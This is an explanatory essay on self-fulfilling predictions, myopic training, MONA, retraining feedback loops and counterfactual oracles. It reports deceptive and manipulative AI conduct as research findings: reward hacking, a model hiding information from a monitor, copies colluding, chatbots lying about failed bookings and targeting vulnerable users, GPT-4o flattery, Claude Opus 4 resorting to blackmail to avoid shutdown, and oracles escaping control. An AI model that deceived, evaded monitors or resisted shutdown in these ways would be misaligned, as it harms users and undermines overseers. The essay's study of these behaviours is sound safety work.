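The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, so most of what these models pass forward seems to be breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues also estimated how much preparing for later tokens worsens prediction of the next one. They trained a model that could concentrate entirely on the next token while reading the ordinary model's activations from earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

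Preparation mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues further trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. The task matters too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity mostly carried information about the next few tokens on text generated from a formal grammar, but about tokens much further ahead when the model had to find a path.

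A language model's reasoning isn't myopic, even when its training objective is only to predict the next token, but this doesn't mean the model has a far-sighted objective. Suppose a model is predicting a rhyming couplet and works out the likely rhyme before the second line begins. This helps it predict each word on the way, and it can still give its best estimate of each word's probability. Reinforcement learning on finished poems, by contrast, credits every word with the quality of the whole poem, so a model can learn to choose a weaker word now because it leads to a better rhyme later. Most chatbots have had some training of this kind.

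### Copies that reason alike

Reasoning about identical predecessors could stop a myopic agent from pressing a harmful button, but it could also lead predictors to manipulate events. Suppose a new copy of the bank predictor makes each day's forecast and minimizes only that day's loss. Exaggerating raises today's copy's loss by 0.1 and lowers tomorrow's copy's loss by 0.5. Under causal decision theory, today's copy has no reason to exaggerate.

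Evidential decision theory counts what a choice is evidence for, as well as what it causes. If today's copy exaggerates, yesterday's copy probably did too, since it went through the same reasoning, and today's question will then be easy. Let a be the probability that yesterday's copy exaggerated given that today's does, and b the probability given that today's doesn't. Exaggerating lowers today's expected loss if

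0.5(a − b) > 0.1,

that is, if the difference is more than 20 percentage points. Nearly identical copies could easily exceed that. Each would exaggerate for the sake of its own score, and all of them together would keep the panic going without exchanging a single message.

But if today's copy can see that a panic has already started, it knows what yesterday's copy did, and its own choice gives it no further evidence about that. An evidential reasoner would then be honest, unless it followed whatever policy it would have chosen before looking. Demski calls agents that use what they already know in this way more partial, because they give up a channel of influence. Demski also classes causal decision theory as more partial than evidential decision theory, for much the same reason.

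The Q-learning agents that cooperated with themselves did something similar, though they were only averaging rewards. Their estimate of an action's value depended partly on what had usually come before it. Context swapping worked on those agents, but it might not work on identical copies that reasoned evidentially, because each copy would enter an environment that another copy had just left.

Myopic training doesn't determine which decision theory a network will follow. If the network's forecasts can't affect the training data, both theories lead to the same honest answers and therefore the same loss. To find out which theory the trained system follows, a developer would have to test it in situations where the two lead to different answers.

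### Rewards from outside the episode

A reward-seeking system might also respond to offers from people not involved in its training. Suppose someone publicly promises to run many copies of the bank predictor next year, and to give them high scores if today's predictor understates the danger to a certain bank. A predictor that seeks only a high official score for today's forecast has no reason to respond. But a predictor might accept the offer if it seeks reward for its copies wherever they run, or if it assigns significant probability to already being one of next year's copies.

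Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses the term "fitness-seekers" for systems that pursue reward, continued deployment or something similar. Its essay *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes systems that seek reward over a whole episode from systems that seek the return on a single action. The two would usually behave the same and be equally useful, but according to the essay, the second kind is less likely to try to take power. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that many fitness-seekers would be satisfied with little, so people or other AI systems could bribe them, perhaps even without access to the company that runs them.

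The o3 experiment with broken promises doesn't test this, because the invented documents described the grader of the current task. To test it with a similar method, researchers could train two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims about what some distant party will reward next year, then check whether the copies behave differently today. If they did, calling each task a separate episode would give much less protection than it seems to.

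### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopic training has an obvious practical drawback, which is that many useful tasks take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training strengthens the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval,

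where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer looks ahead, but training never credits an action with what actually happens afterwards.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in an unwanted way by combining several steps that wouldn't have worked separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards in the episode. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for that step. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

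The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether training credited the first step with the reward from the second. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of myopic training well.

In one of these environments, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The pattern held over ten training runs with each method. Farquhar and colleagues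 had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

In the other environment, the model had to summarize loan applications without revealing a protected characteristic, and then make decisions from its summaries alone. In the simulated data, knowing that characteristic helped the model score well. Ordinary training taught the model to hide it in the tone of the summaries, where a monitor didn't notice it, and the decisions changed when the researchers changed only that characteristic. With MONA, the same change didn't affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without the hidden information.

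The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents trained to look further ahead were more likely to learn to do this. A fully myopic agent with good approval pushed in one box and stopped. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still did well without blocking the camera.

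The result depended on how the overseer produced its approval. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish each case and used its final score as approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to pass on the hidden information without the monitor catching it and so influence the frozen model's decision. Its training was still myopic, but the approval now depended on real consequences, so the model again had an incentive to manipulate them.

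This safety comes with a loss of performance. If the overseer's foresight is perfect, MONA finds the best possible policy, and if approval is based on an accurate estimate of how well an expert would do from each point, MONA's policy is at least as good as the expert's. But like other approval-directed agents, a MONA agent is limited by what its overseer can recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would learn a move like the one AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder. They considered the method unnecessary for early 2025 systems and meant it for much more capable ones. They also tested it on a series of auctions, expecting bidders to collude under ordinary training and MONA to prevent this. The bidders didn't settle into collusion under either method, so the experiment was inconclusive.

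*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the overseer is a trained model. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training. After MONA training with perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's trials ran for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations had a single run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The trials therefore don't show whether a realistic overseer can keep MONA's safety without losing most of its usefulness.

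MONA also controls only what happens within a training run. If developers trained 50 agents this way and kept the one with the highest final score, they would again be selecting for overall results, and they would keep an agent that had happened to find a way to block the camera.

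## How retraining on influenced data can produce goal-like behaviour

People react to a deployed model's published outputs, and developers usually then train a successor on data shaped by those reactions. This retraining loop can run for years, even if developers replace each network after one cycle. Suppose developers retrain the bank predictor every quarter on withdrawals that its own predictions encouraged, and its predictions rise each time. An onlooker might say that the system is trying to cause bank runs. The onlooker might be partly right even if every network in the series is completely myopic, because the rise comes from the whole cycle.

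### Telling a goal from a slope

A steady drift in one direction doesn't make a process goal-like, since glaciers move that way too. Two tests are more informative. In the return test, we disturb the process and see whether it comes back to the same end state. In the detour test, we block its route and see whether it reaches that state another way.

A ball rolling into a valley passes only the return test. It rolls back down if someone kicks it up the slope, but if someone builds a fence across the slope, it stops against the fence. A thermostat also passes only the return test, since it can't find another way to heat the room when someone unplugs the heater. A hungry rat in a maze passes both tests. When an experimenter closes its usual corridor, the rat tries others until it reaches the food.

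Passing the detour test doesn't prove that anything represents the end state. When a landslide dams a river, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point of the bank and runs on towards the sea. The water needs no map because it presses against the whole bank at once and flows through any gap. Machine learning can get round obstacles similarly, by trying many variations and keeping the ones that score well.

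### Why feedback need not take over

Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a model trained on the results of its own influence often won't run out of control. In Hardt's example, a click on a platform is 90% due to where the model displays an item and 10% due to the item's quality, yet repeated retraining still settles on quality.

A simplified rule shows why. Let x be the model's score for a video, q the video's quality, and x′ the score after the next retraining:

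x′ = 0.9x + 0.1q

If q is 100 and the score starts at zero, the next scores are 10, 19 and 27.1. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the score gets 65% of the way to 100 in ten rounds and 90% in 22. The model's influence only repeats the previous score, and quality moves each new score towards 100. If somebody resets the score to 300, it falls back towards 100 at the same rate, so the loop passes the return test.

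Hardt's general version lets quality contribute αq to the average outcome and the model's own score contribute βx. It also lets developers add a penalty, δ, that shrinks large scores, a technique called regularization. Retraining then gives

x′ = (αq + βx) / (1 + δ)

and the scores settle at αq / (1 + δ − β), provided that the feedback β is smaller than 1 + δ. With α at 0.1, β at 1.5 and no penalty, the scores grow without limit. With δ at 1, they settle at a fifth of each video's quality, so a video of quality 100 gets a score of 20 and one of quality 50 gets 10. The ranking is right, but the absolute numbers are wrong. Developers who need only the ranking can also rescale all the scores to a fixed overall size after every round, which works for positive feedback of any strength.

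The proof requires that part of the outcome not depend on the model and that each retraining have enough data to find the best prediction. Every kind of item must also keep appearing in the data, though how often it appears may change. The ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose the outcome for each of two videos is 10% of its quality plus a percentage of the model's score. That percentage is 50 for the first video and 90 for the second, perhaps because the platform displays the second kind more prominently. If the first has a quality of 100 and the second 50, their scores settle at 20 and 50, and the worse video ranks higher.

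Developers can measure this influence from three successive models. In the simple example, the score rises by 10 and then by 9, so the strength of the feedback is the ratio of the two changes, 0.9. A developer can use this ratio to calculate the end point of 100 without retraining for years, but only if quality and the strength of the feedback stay constant.

Hardt's loop fails the detour test because, if the platform stops showing a video, that video's score stops changing and nothing else in the loop compensates. The loop's end point also comes from the videos and the audience, so it would be odd to call it the model's goal.

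The same mathematics applies to language models trained partly on their predecessors' text. If each new training set is 10% human text and 90% text from the latest model, the difference between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round. Developers usually keep their old data, however, which slows the correction. If they add human and generated text to a growing pool in the same one-to-nine proportion, halving the remaining difference takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. In Hardt's idealized version, a model trained with no human text stays exactly where it started, although experiments with real, limited samples have found that such models can lose the rarer parts of their data.

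### Cut-offs and early mistakes

Many decisions depend on whether a prediction is above a cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can change the outcome abruptly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an extreme case, similar to the Covid-19 example, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

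Farina and Perdomo show that a modified procedure, smoothed retraining, avoids this. The developer trains each new model on all the data so far, then deploys a model drawn at random from the whole series. In the extreme case, starting from 0, the forecasts run 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and approach ½. They prove that for a broad class of losses, the random mixture becomes performatively stable on average no matter how people react to the predictions, even if those reactions change abruptly as the predictions change.

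This is a strong result about runaway retraining, but it shows little about whether the stable forecasts are accurate or harmless. A forecast of one half is still wrong by half every time, since the outcome is always 0 or 1. Stability means only that further retraining wouldn't help, so a predictor can be stable even when its forecast of a 99% chance of failure is what ruins the bank.

Cut-offs can also lock in an early mistake. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that a lender who relies on a model may end up with data only on the loans it approved. Suppose a lender serves 100 groups of customers, each with a 90% chance of repaying any loan, and keeps lending to a group only while at least 80% of its past loans were repaid. After 20 loans to each group, about four groups will have repaid 15 or fewer through bad luck. The lender cuts them off and collects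 no more data on them, so it gets the same low estimate at every retraining.

The lender corrects the opposite mistake, because if it overestimates a group, it keeps lending and sees the defaults. So the loop gradually excludes people, though nobody designed it to and nothing in it gains from their exclusion. The loop also fails the return test, because a good group that falls below the cut-off by accident never rises back above it. Lending to a few rejected applicants at random would fix this, since it restores Hardt's condition that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data.

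Fybish and Susnjak describe a harsher version in medicine, where models predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient's death is then recorded as a correct prediction. In this case, no missing data would alert anyone to the problem. To detect it, a hospital would have to find out what happens to similar patients who stay on treatment.

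### Recommenders that change their users

In all these loops, the developers retrain for accuracy, and any influence on people is a by-product. Other training methods select systems for their effects on people. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees, are the oldest example. A company can train one to get the next click, or use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over many visits. The second method also rewards recommendations that raise later engagement by changing the user's tastes.

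In an early demonstration, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) used Q-learning to train a recommender on a simple simulated media service. The recommender learned a policy that worked by changing the simulated users' preferences.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect more fully, also in simulation. The researchers represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with everyone starting near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could engage them more easily. Users' tastes also drifted towards whatever they expected the service to supply. The researchers then compared a myopic recommender with one trained over a long horizon.

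Each recommender received three scores. The first, engagement, compared its choices with the tastes users had at the time. The second compared the same choices with the tastes users started with, and the third with the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by starting tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
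| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got about 31% more engagement by moving users to one part of the circle. Judged by their original tastes, what they ended up watching had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender moved users the same way, but less. For the last row, Carroll and colleagues added the other two measures to the training objective. This reduced engagement by 30% and kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been.

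The penalty changed what training rewarded, so it doesn't count as a detour test. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the simulation so that a long-horizon system could gain from shifting preferences, which may not be true of every real platform. The two studies show that ordinary training methods will find this strategy when it increases reward. They don't show how often it would do so with real people, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

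### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Language models trained on user feedback provide newer evidence and come closer to passing the detour test. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made replies that users liked more likely and those they disliked less likely, and the updated chatbot went into the next round.

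Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned to do harm in all four settings tested. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. When people were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users it had booked their ticket. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so none of this required a long horizon.

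In the therapy setting, the researchers then varied what share of users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were the same as before training, so a company that looked only at averages would have found nothing wrong.

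In the booking setting, users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted that the tool had failed. They couldn't see the failure themselves, so lying got better ratings. In further training runs, the researchers used a second language model to screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoided admitting the failure, and the screening model was less likely to notice it.

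The screen removed only the behaviour it recognized, and training strengthened whatever was left that users rated well. This resembles the dammed river more than the rat, because no part of the process had to know that lying was now off limits or look for a substitute. The result also comes from comparing separate training runs, with and without the screen. It therefore shows that training produces a different behaviour when the first is screened out from the start, but it doesn't show a finished chatbot changing its approach.

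Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intention by letting one of their chatbots write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own benefit. Written reasoning can differ from the process that produced the reply, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it. Their users were also simulated, and they call the setting with uncertain users unrealistic. Still, the 2% result suggests that a few real users who respond like the simulated ones could be enough to produce similar behaviour.

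OpenAI had a milder problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

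User approval influenced the outcome a second time, when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. A small group of users tried it and liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had recognized the mistake, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

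The episode is good evidence that selecting for approval can produce flattery at scale without anybody intending it. It is weaker evidence that the ratings in particular were responsible, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also covers only one round of the loop before people interrupted it. A return test would have required OpenAI to remove the flattery, keep choosing updates by the same ratings, and see whether the flattery came back.

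In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that users enjoy at first but later regret. But in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the longer horizon made matters worse because it rewarded the recommender for changing what users liked. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target only if OpenAI can distinguish users whom the model has served well from users whose standards it has changed.

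### Text by and about earlier models

Models can influence their successors without any ratings, because later models train on text that earlier ones wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a form of this that they called subliminal learning. They told one model that it loved cats, had it produce lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy sometimes came to prefer cats, although the lists contained only numbers.

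If traits commonly passed from model to model in this way, removing objectionable text from the training data wouldn't stop them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's existing parameters unchanged and adjusting a much smaller set of added ones. In one experiment with the model Qwen, training on 10,000 lists raised the share of answers naming the wolf as a favourite animal from 8.9% to 50.4%. This was with the most effective size of added set and the same opening instructions in training and testing. Without those instructions in the test, the share was only 12.9%. When the researchers trained all of the model's parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

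Developers train all the parameters when they build a new model from scratch, so these results make subliminal learning an unlikely way for a trait to persist through a series of new models, though they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects when they trained models through OpenAI's service, whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose.

Even if traits passed reliably from one model to the next, that would only be inheritance. A preference for wolves would be passed on whether or not it had ever affected anyone. Selection for effects also requires that some traits get passed on more often because of what they do. For example, users might share a charming model's conversations more widely than a dull one's, and those conversations might then enter the next training set.

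In training data, text about AI could matter more than text by AI. If people write about models that misbehave, and the next model learns from this writing how AI systems act, misbehaviour might perpetuate itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested part of this idea by comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter language models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One had ordinary web text, and another had the same kind of text with most mentions of AI filtered out. The other two had added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

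They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. The questions came in two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
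| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence of a growing inclination to misbehave, and there was no rise on the second set. The large effect came from the stories of good behaviour, which made the model choose the misaligned option less often. Part of this improvement remained after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, after the same further training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier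 to train away later.

A complete loop would have three steps: a model behaves in some way, people write about it, and a successor learns from what they wrote. The experiment covers only the last step. A 2025 test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in which the model resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, may illustrate more of the loop. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports the company's view that the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. News stories about the blackmail are now part of that text. But this is Anthropic's diagnosis of one model, and it doesn't establish whether the new stories affect later models.

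AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the problem will fade. It accepts that the effect can occur, and cites as the clearest example a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on invented documents about its own conduct. But it predicts that the later stages of training will use a growing share of computing power, up to about half by 2026, and so have more influence on a model's values. AI Futures Project admits that it knows of no formal argument linking a share of computing power to a share of values.

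Hardt's equation suggests another reason to expect no runaway feedback. Developers' own examples of good conduct enter every round of training and don't depend on what the last model did, so they play the same role as a video's quality does in the equation. As long as these examples keep some weight, the loop should settle instead of getting worse forever, though it could settle at a worse point than training would reach without the feedback.

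### Personas that users copy

In 2025, some chatbot users described personas that had emerged in long conversations. These personas often sounded mystical and claimed to be conscious. Users saved the text that seemed to bring a persona out and posted it on forums, sometimes because the persona had asked them to. Other people pasted the text into their own chats and got similar personas. A few commentators compared these personas to parasites that use people to reproduce.

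Selection can explain such a pattern without any intention on the chatbot's part. Suppose two personas start equally common. In each round, every ten users of the first persona bring in an average of eleven new users, while every ten users of the second bring in nine. After 20 rounds, the first has grown almost sevenfold, the second has shrunk to an eighth of its original size, and the first is about 55 times as common. If the only difference is that the first persona's text ends with a request to share it, such requests will become common, just as chain letters spread because they include a request to pass them on.

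The personas may therefore be the purest case of selection for effects in this area, because no developer chose the measure of success. But the evidence is poor. It consists mostly of conversations that users chose to publish, so little can be inferred from it about how common the personas are or how many attempts to copy them failed. Similar personas may appear in different places without being copied, because everybody is using the same model. Some of the conversations are probably role-play. And copying among users becomes a retraining loop only if the posts enter later training data and change how later models behave.

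Researchers could settle some of this by randomly giving volunteers different versions of a persona's text, some without the request to share, and counting how many people pass each one on. A test of whether the text keeps spreading after it is blocked would be harder to interpret. If a forum banned the text and a reworded version appeared elsewhere, a devoted user with goals of their own might have reworded and posted it.

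### Is "goal-like" only a description?

A sceptic can say that observers are reading a goal into all these cases, since any process that reaches an outcome can be described afterwards as having aimed for it. Hardt's loop follows an equation, and saying that it "seeks" quality adds nothing to the equation. The chatbot that talked people out of booking resulted from many small updates, each with a complete mechanical explanation.

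The sceptic is right about Hardt's loop, because the equation already predicts everything that a description in terms of goals would, including the return after a disturbance. In the booking experiment, however, the choice of description affects what a developer should expect. A developer who thought that training had taught the chatbot a habit of lying would expect the problem to end once the lies were removed from the training data. One who thought that training was pushing it towards good ratings, by whatever means remained, would expect another trick to replace the lies, which is what happened. A description in terms of goals is useful when it predicts the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried yet, but not when it only retells what has already happened.

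Testing such predictions requires experiments, because observation can mislead even about simpler questions, such as whether a model's predictions affect outcomes at all. Comparing cases the model rated as risky with those it rated as safe doesn't answer that question, because the two groups already differed in ways that led to their ratings. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the results. By their formula, if 5% of cases go wrong after a favourable prediction and 10% after an unfavourable one, a study needs at least 213 cases in each group. If the figures are 5% and 6%, it needs almost 4,000. Small influences can therefore go undetected, and giving random forecasts about real patients would often be unethical.

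Interventions can also show whether goal-like behaviour comes from the training loop or from the chatbot itself. Suppose developers stop training the booking chatbot, then change the service so that users can see when a booking fails. If the frozen chatbot keeps using its old tricks after they stop working, and new ones appear only when training resumes, the tricks come from the training loop. This would fit Kenton and colleagues' view that a training process can be an agent even when the network it produces is not. If the frozen chatbot instead switches to a new trick within a conversation, it is choosing its replies for their effects, and changing the training loop would not be enough to stop it.

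## Questions and scoring rules that remove the reward for steering

A predictor can improve its score by steering events only if its forecasts influence the events used to score it. Developers can break that link by changing which forecasts they score, which answers they allow, what they ask, or how they compare predictors. These methods determine what earns a good score, though a trained system may still pursue something else.

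### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gains the most reward by escaping human control, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. They propose a counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
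2. With a small probability ε, a random draw erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer.
3. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

An answer that tricks its readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because the episode is over before they read it.

The same design removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. Let q₀ be the chance that a bank fails if nobody reads the forecast, and f(p) the chance if people read a forecast of p. The expected Brier loss is

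ε × [(p − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀)] + (1 − ε) × 0.

The function f(p) doesn't appear, because it matters only when people read the forecast, and the score in those cases is always zero. The best report is therefore q₀, whatever the value of ε. For the earlier bank whose depositors react mildly to every forecast, q₀ is 30%, whereas a predictor scored on published forecasts does best by reporting 100%.

Training on erased answers can also distinguish between blind, settling and choosing predictors, which training on historical data can't do. For this bank, the three predictors report 30%, 60% and 100% respectively. When nobody reads the reports, so they can't affect the outcome, their expected losses are 0.21, 0.30 and 0.70. Training therefore favours the blind predictor, which ignores its own influence. Rubi and Johannes point out that this teaches a model to forecast as though nobody will read its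 answer, even when it has good reason to expect that someone will.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that, for a neural network, the design amounts to ordinary training on a random selection of the questions the network answers in use. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) adds that the oracle doesn't need a reward function, since a plain sequence predictor can work the same way.

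### What erasure costs

At a 1% erasure rate, only one question in a hundred is scored. A supervisor who asked about each of 4,000 banks once a quarter would get about 40 scores from each round, after a wait of up to two years. Detecting a one-percentage-point error in forecasts of 50% takes about 10,000 scored answers, so the supervisor would have to ask about a million questions.

Raising the erasure rate produces more scores but withholds more answers from users. They will be tempted to ask again, especially about important matters, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that they must not. If the oracle expects users to ask a second oracle after an erasure, it scores best by forecasting a world where people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably break this rule in practice, perhaps by rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts. Operators can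 use a single random draw to decide whether to erase the answers to several related questions, and add up the scores, so that a published answer to one doesn't reveal the erased answer to another.

The automated system must also be able to find out what happened. If an oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work and its answer is erased, it can learn from that answer only if somebody tests the treatment anyway.

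Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies earned from 0 to 25. If people read it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased answers, meaning forecasts nobody read, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published answers. For a company that would earn 6 if the forecast went unread, it learned to forecast 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication. The experiment shows that a forecast that is accurate when nobody reads it can be far from the profit that follows publication. It doesn't test resistance to manipulation, because nothing in the training could have taught the network to manipulate anyone.

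*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the world model that the oracle uses to choose its answer. Users then receive every answer, but developers can no longer check that model against real outcomes from cases where nobody read the answer.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its developers consider safe. It might pick which of 26 stocks will do best next week, with a reward of 1 if its choice comes first, 0.96 if it comes second, and so on down to 0. Even a superhuman persuader can't do much with the name of a company, though it may be dangerous if it can write a page of text.

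The list limits how much the oracle can communicate, but an answer on the list can still cause harm by itself. A bank predictor that rounds to the nearest five points has 21 possible answers, or about 4.4 bits. At the run-prone bank from the earlier example, any published figure of 70% or more starts a run, so seven of the 21 answers would ruin it. A stock pick can likewise come true because investors act on it.

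Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. They also suggest ways to score answers when events alone don't show whether they were right. For example, if the oracle recommends a research project, a funder could pay for that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

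Short answers can also add up to a long message. Suppose developers consider messages of up to 5 bits safe, but need 10 bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits of the answer each. But if they can't score one half until they have both, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both could get higher scores from its effect. To prevent this, the developers would have to check and score the first half before asking for the second. For the same reason, a single low-bandwidth oracle must maximize only its next score. Otherwise, it could spread a message over its answers to many questions.

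### Asking about a world in which nobody reads the answer

A user can ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, instead of erasing real answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this idea for language models that predict text from a model of the world. A prompt acts as a condition, in that the language model infers what kind of world would contain that text and then predicts what comes next.

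This inference can go wrong when the condition is unlikely. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so if the prompt establishes that they did, unusual explanations become more likely. Suppose the model assigns a one in 10,000 chance to people simply ignoring its answer, and a one in 100,000 chance to a hostile AI having taken control and making them ignore it. Given that everybody ignored the answer, the chance of a takeover rises to about 9%. The user might then receive text from a world run by a hostile AI, perhaps written by that AI.

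Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a random draw to make the condition less strange. People commit in advance to ignoring the answer if a random number generator produces a certain result, and the prompt describes a world in which it did. If that result comes up 1% of the time and the model treats the generator as fair, the result is no evidence of a takeover. But a prompt can only supply observations, and the model may assign some probability to somebody having rigged the generator. If it assumes that a hostile AI would always rig the generator to produce that result, the chance of a takeover in the example rises a hundredfold, to 0.1%. A rarer result would raise it further. The people in the imagined world might also notice that something improbable had happened, conclude that they were in a simulation, and behave differently.

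Other predictors cause a harder problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose counterfactual oracles forecast the same prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but expects people to read the other's. For the bank with mild reactions, if one oracle reports 30%, the other should report 45%, and the first should then report 52.5%. The two reports are consistent only when both are 60%, the fixed point that each oracle was supposed to ignore. At the run-prone bank, the same process could end with both reporting 99%. The companies could use a shared random draw to erase both answers at once. If they used separate draws, each with a 1% chance of erasing an answer, both answers would be erased only once in 10,000 questions.

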